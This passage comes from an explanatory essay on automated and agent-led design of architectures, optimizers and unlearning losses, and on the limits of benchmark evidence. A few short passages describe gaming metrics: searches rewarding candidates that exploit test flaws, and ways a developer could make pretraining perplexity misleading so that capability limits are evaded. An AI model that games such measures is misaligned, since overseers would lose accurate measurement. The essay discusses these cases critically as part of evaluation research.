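An audit checks an architecture against the list and locates any failure. Each type of failure implies a particular repair. Guo and Matusik tried this on four families of architectures. In one case, adding well-placed shortcuts for information raised accuracy by 46 percentage points. In another, correcting a geometric interference problem raised retrieval accuracy from 0% to 100%. Generic fixes did much worse, and control experiments confirmed that the gains came from repairing the diagnosed fault.

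This is good evidence that structural checks can explain why a network fails. But they aren't a specification for a good network, and Guo and Matusik acknowledge that the Atlas "does not guarantee task performance". Some of the requirements are desirable only up to a point. For example, a network that names the animal in a photograph has to discard almost all the information in the photograph. The checks are useful because if an architecture destroys information early, training can't determine which information to keep.

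### What "verified" means in Genesys

Systems that design architectures already use exact checks, but only to filter out broken designs. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes one such system, Genesys, which starts from five architectures designed by people, including GPT and Mamba2. Language-model agents propose changes to a block, a reviewing agent scores each proposal, and other agents write the code one unit at a time.

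A program called the symbolic checker then confirms that the code is valid Python in the required format, and that the network can initialize and run forward and backward passes. It also tests for causality, differentiability and unused weights. The last check is a short training run on a small collection of text, to test whether the gradients are stable, the loss falls and the amount of computation is reasonable.

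These checks greatly help the agents produce working code. In a test with 100 proposals, 92% of the designs from the full system passed, but only 30% passed when the agents designed without the checker's feedback. A design can pass and still be trivial, however. When the agents wrote each block in one go instead of unit by unit, 73% of the designs passed, but many of these were trivial ones such as basic convolutional networks.

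For Cheng and colleagues, "verified" has a different meaning from the one in computer science. A verified design is one that the system has trained on text and then evaluated on benchmarks. Genesys produced 1,162 new designs and verified 1,062 of them in this sense. Its quality measure, which the researchers call fitness, is

F(B) = average of Perf(B, D, S) over all benchmarks D and model sizes S

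where B is the block and Perf is its measured performance. The definition is exact, but it fails the first test of an exact specification because it names particular benchmarks. Most of the verification also took place at very small sizes. The plan allowed for training 1,000 models with 14 million weights, and only five with 350 million.

Without these benchmark scores, the code checks couldn't guide Genesys's search towards better architectures. Cheng and colleagues ran a version of the system that kept the checks but chose designs for further work at random. Over the first 500 designs, average fitness rose by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the full system.

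The headline result is that the best designs outperformed known models on six of nine benchmarks at the 350-million size. This counts five new designs together. No single design beat all the older models on more than three of the nine:

| Design | Benchmarks where it beat every older model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Geogate | 3 | 61.81 |
| HMamba | 3 | 60.61 |
| HippoVQ | 1 | 59.80 |
| SRN | 1 | 59.57 |
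| VQH | 1 | 59.05 |
| GPT (older) | – | 61.78 |

Geogate's average across the nine benchmarks is 0.03 points higher than GPT's. One of the benchmarks, WNLI, has only 71 questions, so one more right answer there would raise a model's average by about 0.16 points. The results do support the weaker claim that Genesys can design architectures about as good as the ones it started from, which is still impressive for an automated system.

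### Larger models, same kind of evidence

Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked with larger models in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*. In their AIRA-Compose system, 11 agents have 24 hours to combine known building blocks. The agents train candidates with millions of weights, and the researchers scale the best designs up to 350 million, one billion and three billion weights. This produced 14 architectures, some of which are variants of the transformer, while the rest mix transformer layers with Mamba layers.

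Here a design is accepted if it trains well at the larger size. After pretraining with one billion weights, the new architectures consistently beat both Meta's Llama 3.2 architecture and the designs from an earlier search system, Composer. The best transformer variant improved accuracy on downstream tasks by 2.4% over Llama 3.2, and the best hybrid by 3.8%. This is more convincing than a result from tiny models because the designs kept their advantage at a larger size. It doesn't establish that they would keep it at a hundred billion weights, and Pepe and colleagues offer no theorem that would.

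In a companion system, AIRA-Design, 20 agents wrote new attention mechanisms and training scripts. On two tasks from Long Range Arena, a benchmark of long inputs, their architectures came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human designs. On another benchmark, agents had a fixed time to train a language model, which was scored by the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using its predictions. An agent that used Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.968 bits per byte, which is lower, and therefore better, than any published result. The time limit is an exact requirement on the training script, but the script's quality is measured on one collection of text.

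The same split appears in the instructions that researchers give to agents that design architectures. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) lists hard constraints, such as the number of weights, the input and output format, and the device's limits, but also asks for superior performance, which a fixed evaluation program measures. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) tells agents that the system will evaluate their designs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but that the designs "should be generalizable to other computer vision tasks". The agents must also give a reason why each design should work and a result that would disprove it. This asks for some of the understanding that a bare search leaves out, but it still takes an experiment to find out whether the reason is right.

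Meeting the hard constraints is becoming very easy. In *On the Architectural Complexity of Neural Networks*, Cooper, Meyer and colleagues (2026) developed a mathematical description of network structure and used it to build more than 3,000 new architectures automatically. When so many candidates are well formed, that property gives little reason to choose any one of them.

Exact properties are more valuable when the aim is to protect a model that already works. In *Weight-Space Micromachines*, Papailiopoulos (2026) had AI agents write small modules, such as a calculator or a mistake detector, and attach them to a finished language model. The original weights stay fixed, and the combined model is bit-for-bit identical to the original until a module switches on. That guarantee doesn't depend on a benchmark, but the modules' benefit has to be measured. With modules attached, a small Qwen model's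 score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, rose from 41% to 55%. A calculator module's arithmetic can also be specified exactly, but when the module should switch on depends on what people write.

### Training objectives

Training objectives have exact properties too. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and a model must predict p, the probability of heads. Language models normally train on the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p if the coin lands heads and −log(1 − p) if it lands tails. Its average is lowest at p = 0.7, the true probability. If the loss were instead the distance between p and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, the average would be 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p. This is lowest at p = 1, so the model would learn to predict heads with certainty.

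The cross-entropy result holds for every coin and for any number of possible outcomes, which makes it a useful reason to prefer one objective to another. But it describes the best possible prediction with unlimited data, and a real model learns from a finite sample. It also assumes that people want the model to predict the data. After training a model to do this, developers usually train it further to be helpful or to solve problems, using different objectives.

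One common later stage is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives rewards. A classical rule makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. People derived this rule from the formula for expected reward and can prove that, on average, it changes the weights in the direction that raises expected reward fastest.

In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) had a machine find the learning rule instead. Their rule is a neural network that takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and produces targets, and the agent adjusts itself towards those targets. The researchers trained this network across a large population of agents in many environments, changing its weights so that agents that learned from it earned more reward. Some of the agents' predictions have no assigned meaning,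 and the rule determines what they come to stand for.

The resulting rule beat all earlier ones on a benchmark of Atari video games. It also outperformed several leading methods on benchmarks it hadn't encountered during its own training, which is better evidence that it is a general learning rule. But the proof for the classical rule doesn't carry over, because nobody derived the new one from expected reward, and even someone who can read all its weights has no formula to compare it with.

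A search may also replace the whole method. In one task from *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can improve training algorithms, an agent discarded GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. It got a perfect score by using imitation learning, where a model copies demonstrations, together with DAgger, which adds the correct actions for situations the model gets into. This solution is fine for anyone who only needs that task done, but it is limited as a general replacement for GRPO. Imitation requires a source of correct actions, and people often use reinforcement learning because they don't have one.

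### When a test defines forgetting

Machine unlearning is unusual because its goal has an exact definition. The task is to remove the influence of some training data, for example because a person has asked a company to delete their records. Unlearning is exact if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training from scratch without that data. Retraining from scratch meets this definition. Another exact method needs less computation. It divides the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a model on each and combines their answers. Deleting one record then requires retraining only one of the 20 models.

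Neither method is practical for a large language model that has already trained on all its data together. Developers instead train the finished model a little more, using a loss that discourages the unwanted answers and protects the rest. *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) uses a language model with four billion weights to write these losses as short Python functions. Each function takes the average log-probabilities of the answers to forget and the answers to keep, under both the current model and a reference model.

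The program discards functions that crash, return an invalid number or have the wrong format. It trains a model with each of the others and ranks them by

score = ½ × utility + ½ × forgetting

where both parts come from a benchmark. The language model then revises the best losses, and the cycle repeats.

On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, the winning loss produced a model that forgot more than a model that had never seen the data. In the table, the three forgetting measures run from 0 to 1, and higher means more forgetting:

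| Model | Wording differs from the answer | Answer is improbable | Answer is hard to extract | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Trained without the data | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| EvoMU | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.65 |

If we average the three forgetting measures and apply the formula, EvoMU's model scores 0.82 and the model trained without the data scores 0.71. The model trained without the data is what unlearning should produce under the exact definition, but it scores lower because its answers can still share words with the right ones. For example, when asked where an invented author was born, a model that was never trained on text about the author may still write "The author was born in" and then guess a city. A model would have to avoid even these common words to score 1.00.

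The benchmark therefore gives a higher score for suppressing an answer than for not knowing it. Suppressed data can come back, which is not a risk for a model that never saw the data. Batorski and Swoboda cite findings by other researchers that harmless further training can restore data a model seemed to have forgotten, and that quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits, can undo much of the apparent forgetting.

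Batorski and Swoboda also found that the best losses differed substantially between benchmarks. They conclude that developers should fit the loss to the data instead of looking for a universal one. That is probably good advice, but it means that a loss that works on one dataset is not guaranteed to work on another.

### Redesign during training

All these methods produce something definite, such as a block, a rule or a loss, before the final training run starts, but some newer systems don't. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked GPT-6 Astra to improve a small language model at mathematics without using gradients. Astra examined the weights, found a fault that made the model's reasoning go in circles, and changed 0.016% of the weights directly. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra decided on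 each change by reasoning about that particular network, so there is no update rule that a convergence theorem could describe.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights edits itself. It tests each edit on practice problems, which serve as a benchmark, and submits only the edits that work.

doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) takes this furthest. The company put an AI agent inside a training run, where it reads the network's internal state and looks for things the network is failing to learn. The agent can then change the data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture while training continues. It even builds its own measuring tools. One of them, the "phantom gradient", measures what the network needs but doesn't yet have.

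The agent changes the architecture mainly by writing short programs and inserting them as new layers. doubleAI argues that programs generalize by construction because they apply the same rule to every input. This is true of the program itself, but the rule may be wrong, and the surrounding network learns from data how much to rely on each program.

One experiment used CLRS-Text, a collection of problems from classical algorithms. An ordinary transformer solved problems of the sizes it had trained on but did badly on sizes in between, even with twice as much training. With the agent's layers, accuracy at those in-between sizes rose from 33% to 79%. Each answer can be checked against an exact condition, but the network that produces the answers has only a measured accuracy.

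A developer could require every change to pass the structural checks. The agent might have to prove, for instance, that each new layer is causal or that it stays within a memory limit. Those proofs would remain valid as the network changed, but they would not show that the change was an improvement, because a do-nothing block satisfies the same conditions.

Examining the finished design after training would not be enough either. doubleAI compared layers that the agent grew during training with the same layers present from the start, and found that the timing mattered. A developer who trained the final architecture from scratch would therefore be using a different training procedure, and couldn't count on getting the same model.

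## What a benchmark score establishes about a component

A benchmark comparison between optimizers or architectures is good evidence about the tasks it covers. How much it implies about other tasks depends on how many tasks the researchers included, how they chose them and how well they tuned each candidate.

### Two claims about an optimizer

Someone choosing an optimizer would like to know whether a claim of this kind is true:

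*For every model, dataset and scale in some class, this optimizer trains a model at least as good as the alternative would with the same amount of computation.*

A benchmark supports a narrower claim:

*On these eight tasks, with the settings tuned in this way, this optimizer reached the target score sooner.*

Anyone with enough computing power can check the narrower claim by repeating the runs. The broader claim also covers models that nobody has designed yet, so no set of runs can settle it. It could still serve as a specification if somebody defined the class of models exactly and proved the claim for every model in it, but even defining the class is difficult.

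### No free lunch

The class can't include every possible task, because of a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Suppose a search method looks for a high score among a finite number of candidates and never tests the same candidate twice. For any two such methods, a and b,

Σ_f P(y | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(y | f, m, b)

Here f is one way of assigning scores to the candidates, y is a list of scores from the first m tests, and the sum runs over every possible f. The two methods have the same probability of finding any given list of scores when that probability is averaged over all problems. This is the "no free lunch" theorem.

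With three candidates that each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible problems. A method that tests the candidates in the order 1, 2, 3 finds a score of 1 on its first test in four of the eight, by its second test in six, and by its third in seven. The order 3, 1, 2 gives the same counts, and so does any rule that picks the next candidate based on the scores so far, because an untested candidate scores 1 in exactly half of the problems consistent with those scores.

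Wolpert had proved a similar result for learning a year earlier. Suppose a model has to label two new photographs as cat or dog. There are four possible answer keys, and if all four count equally, every pair of guesses gets one photograph right on average, whichever optimizer trained the model. If one optimizer does better than another on some tasks, it must do worse on the rest by the same total amount.

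In nearly all of the tasks the theorem covers, the right answers are random, and nobody wants a model for those. Real tasks have regularities, such as similar photographs usually having the same label, and one optimizer could be better than another on every task that has them. But somebody then has to define which tasks have the right regularities.

The class of smooth convex functions is exact, but it leaves out neural networks. "Tasks that people will want networks to do" covers the right cases, but it depends on future data, hardware and tastes, so nobody can check a proof against it. The class of all tasks whose answers a short program can compute is exact but far too broad. Because a cipher is a short program, the class includes predicting the output of a good cipher, which no practical training method learns to do. Narrowing the class to tasks that resemble some existing dataset would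 make it more realistic, but the definition would then refer to particular data.

### How many tasks are enough

Statistics offers a way to avoid the definition. If the benchmark tasks are a random sample from some class, their average is evidence about the average over the whole class, even if nobody can describe it. Hoeffding's inequality gives the strength of this evidence. For n independent measurements between 0 and 1,

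P(|sample average − true average| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 for 95% confidence gives n = ln(40) / (2t²), or about 1.84/t². With t = 0.02, n is about 4,600. A test with 4,600 independent questions therefore measures a trained model's accuracy to within two percentage points at that confidence level, regardless of how the model works.

That calculation is for one finished model. For an optimizer, the independent unit is a whole training task, because 4,600 test images from the same task are evidence about only one task. Repeating the run with different random numbers doesn't add tasks. Suppose we score each task 1 if a new optimizer beats the old one and 0 if it doesn't. With eight tasks, t is 0.48, so if the new optimizer wins six of them, its true win rate could be from 27% to 100%. Reducing t to 0.1 would take 185 tasks.

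Eight is a realistic number of workloads for an optimizer benchmark. A workload is a fixed combination of architecture, dataset and objective. AlgoPerf, a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, had eight basic workloads in its first competition, in 2024. They were not fully independent because they used only six datasets. Two workloads shared one set of photographs, and two others shared one set of speech recordings. Adding workloads takes a lot of compute because every optimizer has to train a full model on each one, usually several times.

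Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, so a sharper calculation is possible when the results are one-sided. If an optimizer's true win rate is p, it wins eight tasks in a row with probability p⁸, which is below 5% when p is below about 0.69. Eight wins out of eight therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the optimizer wins at least about 69% of tasks drawn in the same way. It would have to win 59 in a row to show, with the same confidence, that it wins at least 95% of them.

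These figures hold only if future tasks are drawn in the same way as the benchmark tasks, and in practice they are not. Benchmark designers choose tasks that are public, familiar and small enough to train many times, while developers use the winning optimizer on newer data and much larger models. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not solve this problem, because even 4,600 tasks with models below a billion weights would not show how the optimizer performs on a model with a hundred billion.

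### VeLO on unfamiliar workloads

In 2022, Google researchers introduced VeLO, a learned optimizer they tried to make general by training it on thousands of tasks involving images, text and other data. The training took 4,000 TPU-months, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for a month. They reported that VeLO needed no tuning. On their own test suite, VeLOdrome, it was at least four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate on half the tasks, and 16 times as fast on 14% of them.

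*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) independently tested VeLO on four AlgoPerf workloads against five standard optimizers, all with default settings. The results contradicted three of the original claims about VeLO.

VeLO has one input that needs tuning, the planned number of training steps, although it was claimed to need none. Rezk and colleagues tried two plans, the number of steps that would fill the time limit and three quarters of that number. VeLO reached the target for training loss only with the shorter plan on a workload that predicts clicks on advertisements, and only with the longer plan on one that predicts properties of molecules.

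VeLO also didn't consistently find better solutions. After a fixed number of steps, it had the lowest training loss on only one workload, the molecules. But on that workload it had the highest loss of all six optimizers on validation data, which the researchers had kept out of training. Nesterov momentum, a simple variant of gradient descent, had more than twice VeLO's training loss there (0.033 against 0.015) but the lowest validation loss (0.046 against VeLO's 0.052).

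The researchers measured speed with AlgoPerf's scoring rule, which is based on the time each optimizer takes to reach a target. Let r be an optimizer's time divided by the fastest optimizer's time on the same workload, and let R be a cutoff. The optimizer scores (R − r)/(R − 1) on that workload, or 0 if r is greater than R or it misses the target. Its overall score is the average over all workloads. If R is 4 and an optimizer has ratios of 1, 1.5 and 2.5 on three workloads and misses the target on a fourth, it scores 1, 0.83, 0.5 and 0, for an overall score of 0.58.

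A score of this kind also depends on the competitors. If somebody enters a new optimizer that is twice as fast on the first workload, the old optimizer's ratio there rises from 1 to 2 and its score falls to 0.5, although its runs haven't changed. The target depends on the competitors too, since it comes from the best typical result that any optimizer achieves in three quarters of the time limit.

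Adam scored 1.00 on training loss and VeLO scored 0.19, but on validation loss VeLO scored 0.71 and Adam 0.24. Rezk and colleagues suggest that several workloads were overfitting, so reducing the training loss further made the validation loss worse. VeLO takes longer over each step, so it completed fewer within the time limit and may have benefited from stopping early.

Four workloads are too few to establish that Adam is generally better than VeLO, since Hoeffding's margin for four tasks is ±0.68. But a few failures refute a claim that an optimizer works everywhere without tuning, just as one wrongly sorted list proves that a sorting program has a bug. The VeLOdrome tasks were reportedly more like VeLO's training tasks, which may explain why the original results looked so much better.

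### Speedups that shrink with tuning and scale

Optimizers designed by people have had similar trouble. The usual baseline for language models is AdamW, a version of Adam that also pulls the weights towards zero. Many papers have reported optimizers 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights.

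They measured speed by the amount of text an optimizer needs. For each model size, they fitted a curve to AdamW's results,

L(D) = αD^(−B) + β

where L is the loss after training on D tokens, and α, B and β are constants. From the curve they could calculate how many tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss. If the other optimizer used 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

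Most of the work was tuning. For each optimizer, the researchers changed one setting at a time, such as the learning rate or the batch size (the amount of text used for each update). They kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did. They repeated this for several combinations of model size and amount of data.

The usual baseline in optimizer comparisons was weak. Several earlier papers had used AdamW with settings from GPT-3. For a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer no better than a well-tuned AdamW could therefore have looked twice as fast as the baseline.

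Giving every optimizer the same settings isn't fair either. The best setting for weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, was about 0.6 for Lion, the optimizer found by program search, but only about 0.1 for AdamW. Even a tuned baseline can mislead if another part of the experiment is flawed. The study that introduced the optimizer Sophia tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its software didn't fully shuffle the training data, which greatly lowered AdamW's best learning rate. With proper shuffling, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models below 500 million weights.

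After fair tuning, the largest speedup over AdamW was 1.4 times, and the speedup shrank as models grew. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon and Soap, another matrix-based optimizer, were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, and their lower loss no longer improved the benchmark results. With 193 billion training tokens, the AdamW model averaged 67.15 on the benchmarks and the Muon model averaged 66.98.

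Lion's developers reported that it beat Adam on a wide range of tasks. In tests by Wen and colleagues, it was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, but it fell further behind as models grew. Because Lion uses less memory, this is still a respectable result for a machine-designed optimizer, though weaker than the original benchmarks suggested.

The ranking also depended on details that a headline number leaves out:

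- *Amount of data.* Muon was best with up to about 80 tokens per weight, but Soap and a similar optimizer called Kron overtook it at about 160.
- *Learning rate.* In one experiment, doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value wiped out its lead over an optimizer called Mars.
- *Stopping point.* The loss curves of different optimizers could cross several times as the learning rate shrank towards the end of training, so a comparison halfway through could pick the wrong winner.
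- *Batch size.* Another team found that Mars beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think that this was largely because its most carefully tuned runs used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while theirs used at least 400,000.

### Muon at larger scales

Wen and colleagues also extrapolated from 16 of their runs to predict that Muon would end with a slightly higher loss than AdamW for a model with seven billion weights and about 20 tokens per weight. Someone relying on this benchmark might have concluded that Muon was not worth adopting for large models.

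Developers adopted Muon anyway. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the optimizer's use in production-scale models from the teams behind Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM. Companies that spend millions of dollars on a training run have a strong incentive to choose well. But a model's success doesn't show how good it would have been with AdamW, because companies rarely pay to repeat a full-sized run with a different optimizer.

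Direct comparisons at large scale are more informative. At Nvidia, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 billion, 30 billion and 72 billion weights on one or three trillion tokens of text for *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*. The two larger sizes are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Muon and a stabilized version of Soap consistently beat AdamW. The difference mattered most with very large batches, which let many chips work on the same step. With batches of up to 100 million tokens, models trained with Muon and Soap still learned efficiently from each token, while AdamW's results got worse.

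The extrapolation was for a different amount of data and smaller batches, so these results don't strictly contradict it. The Nvidia team also matched the typical size of the optimizers' updates so that learning rates would carry over between them, which is less thorough than a separate search for each optimizer. But the smaller benchmark missed the conditions under which Muon is most useful, so a benchmark can underrate a component as well as overrate it.

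### After fine-tuning

After a model learns to predict text in pretraining, the long first stage of training, developers usually fine-tune it on smaller datasets, such as mathematics problems or instructions paired with good answers. Li, Gai and colleagues examined whether the optimizer with the lower pretraining loss also produces the model that performs better after fine-tuning, in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (November 2026).

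The researchers did nearly 600 pretraining runs on models with 30 million to 600 million weights, then 29,000 fine-tuning runs on four datasets. After each fine-tuning run, they measured the model's loss on the new task and on the kind of text used in pretraining. Stronger fine-tuning usually lowers the loss on the new task but raises it on the pretraining text, because the model forgets some of what it knew. They therefore compared the best combinations of learning and forgetting that each pretrained model could reach.

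Muon's models always had lower pretraining loss than AdamW's. With little pretraining data, they were also better after fine-tuning, but with enough data AdamW's models learned the new task better and forgot less. Larger models needed less data for this to happen. When the new task was a set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per weight for the smallest models and at 10 for the largest. Developers of large models routinely use more than 10 tokens per weight.

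Li and colleagues explain the reversal with a quantity they call the margin-to-spread ratio. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The margin is the average gap between the right token's score and the wrong ones, and the spread is the standard deviation of the wrong scores. Suppose one model gives the right token a score of 10 and the two wrong tokens scores of 4 and 6. The margin is 5, the spread is 1 and the ratio is 5. If a second model also gives the right token 10 but gives the wrong ones 4.85 and 5.8, its ratio is about 9.8. Both models give the right token a probability of 98%, so they have the same loss.

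For random disturbances of a given size relative to the spread, a higher ratio gives a better guarantee that wrong answers still rank below the right one. In the trained models, Muon had the higher ratio with little data and AdamW with a lot, which is consistent with the results after fine-tuning.

Other experiments point the opposite way. Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, pretrained models with 1.2 billion weights, fine-tuned them on a broad mixture of instructions and averaged their scores on six benchmarks:

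| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Score with 24 billion pretraining tokens | Score with 193 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | AdamW | 15.8 | 22.0 |
| AdamW | Muon | 17.2 | 21.9 |
| Muon | AdamW | 17.0 | 24.7 |
| Muon | Muon | 18.8 | 27.6 |

The larger amount of data is about 160 tokens per weight. If the pattern Li and colleagues found held here, AdamW's models should have been clearly ahead, but Muon's lead grew. The two teams tuned the optimizers differently. Li and colleagues also measured losses on one dataset at a time, while Zhao and colleagues measured the accuracy of answers after general training. Deciding which optimizer's models are better to fine-tune requires a definition of "better", and the ranking may depend on that definition.

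Theorems haven't settled the matter either. Li and colleagues proved that in a simplified memory that stores pairs of random vectors, gradient descent has a higher margin-to-spread ratio than Muon after one step if there are enough pairs to store. The advantage approaches a factor of 3π/8, or about 1.18. Ruan and colleagues proved that in a simplified classification problem, Muon reaches a larger margin than Adam or gradient descent at the same training loss. Both theorems can be true because they concern different problems and slightly different quantities. Experiments are needed to find out which problem is more like a real language model.

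### Equal scores, different behavior

Even a perfectly accurate benchmark can fail to distinguish two models that differ in important ways. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual kind of held-out data but behave differently on other data.

One of their illustrations was a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate equal to the infection rate minus the recovery rate. Rates of 0.3 and 0.1 per day give the same early growth as rates of 0.5 and 0.3, so data from the first few weeks can't distinguish them, and more data from the same weeks would hardly help. But with the first pair of rates, each infected person passes the disease to three others, and the epidemic eventually reaches about 94% of the population.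 With the second pair, each infected person passes it to about 1.7 others, and the epidemic reaches about 68%.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in neural networks. They trained copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies' accuracy was almost the same on ordinary test photographs but varied much more on photographs with artificial distortions such as pixelation. The team found similar variation in medical models, including one tested on eye scans from a type of camera missing from its training data.

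If random numbers alone can make this much difference, a new optimizer or architecture can too. Ruan and colleagues tested for such a difference directly by damaging the input of image models and small language models, and found that those trained with Muon were consistently more robust to this damage than those trained with Adam. The fine-tuning results may be another example. Zhao and colleagues took their architecture, data and many of their settings from Wen and colleagues, who had found almost equal benchmark averages for AdamW and Muon at this model size and amount of data. After fine-tuning, the gap between the best AdamW-pretrained and Muon-pretrained models was 5.6 points.

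The usual remedy is to add stress tests for the behavior that matters, such as accuracy on blurred images or with an unfamiliar camera. This works well for problems people can anticipate. But each new test only samples behavior, so two models with the same results on every test can still differ on something nobody thought to include.

### Perplexity as a measure of capability

Most comparisons of pretraining optimizers use the pretraining loss or perplexity. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that comes next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of ¼ has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. In late 2026, leading AI companies disagreed publicly about how much can be learned from the loss.

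In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and to help set shared safety limits. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards training better predictors of text as the main source of progress in AI. OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before, but note that all the measurements come from one held-out dataset of OpenAI's own code.

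Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to relying on it for limits, partly because it doesn't include the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a general measure of capability as 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable.

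Kaplan's other objections are about incentives. A company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, and a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry greater risks. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of a misleading loss. If a model never writes the letter Z because it gives Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, since −log 0 is infinite. The model could still be extremely capable. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would notice such a crude trick, but that subtler ones probably exist. They still support the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits.

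Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of those advances for open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result changed little whether perplexity was measured on code, web pages or other text. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models. If it does, a search for better reinforcement learning methods could make models much more capable without changing their pretraining loss.

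## What happens when a search is run against a benchmark

Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers that researchers had already proposed, whereas an automated search may score thousands of candidates on one benchmark and keep only the winner. The winner's score is weaker evidence of quality than the same score would be for a candidate chosen in advance, because the search also favors candidates that got lucky or benefited from flaws in the test. The number of candidates searched does not weaken a proof that a program meets a fixed specification.

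### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose 100 candidates are equally good, and each would answer half of all possible questions correctly. On a test of 200 questions, their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. Most will score close to 50%, but the luckiest will score about 59%. Anyone who sees only that score will think the search found a nine-point improvement.

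If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the winner's expected excess depends only on σ and the number of candidates:

| Equally good candidates | Expected excess of the best score | On the 200-question test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ | 5.4 points |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 8.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 11.5 points |

The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates. Even a million candidates would raise it only to about 4.9σ, and quadrupling the number of questions halves σ, so developers can offset a longer search with a larger test.

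Candidates differ in quality, so a search usually finds some improvement. But if those differences are small compared with the noise, most of the winner's lead is luck. If the candidates' true scores had a standard deviation of one point, the best of 100 on this test would score about 9.2 points above the average candidate, but its true score would be only about 0.7 points above average.

Testing programs for correctness on a sample of inputs has the same weakness. Suppose a search tries 1,000 faulty sorting programs, each of which fails on one list in a thousand. A test on 3,000 random lists has a 95% chance of catching each faulty program, but about 50 will pass, and the search may return one of them. Requiring a complete check or a proof would rule out all 1,000. The remaining risk is that a long search happens to hit a bug in the proof checker, which is another reason to use several checkers.

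The standard remedy for a benchmark is to keep some test questions out of the search and use them once, to score the winner. The winner's luck on the old questions doesn't carry over to the new ones, so its new score is unbiased. But if the developer tries ten finalists on the new questions and reports the best score, selection among those ten biases the result again. An optimizer has to be retested on new training tasks, which are scarce and expensive. New questions also tend to come from the same source as the old ones and share their flaws.

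### Code evolution and simple baselines

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reports a clear case of this effect. In code evolution, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, building on earlier ones that scored well. The researchers tested systems that design scaffolds, which are programs that call a language model several times to answer a question. Each system chose its best scaffold by accuracy on the 2024 questions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the chosen scaffolds were then tested on the 2025 questions.

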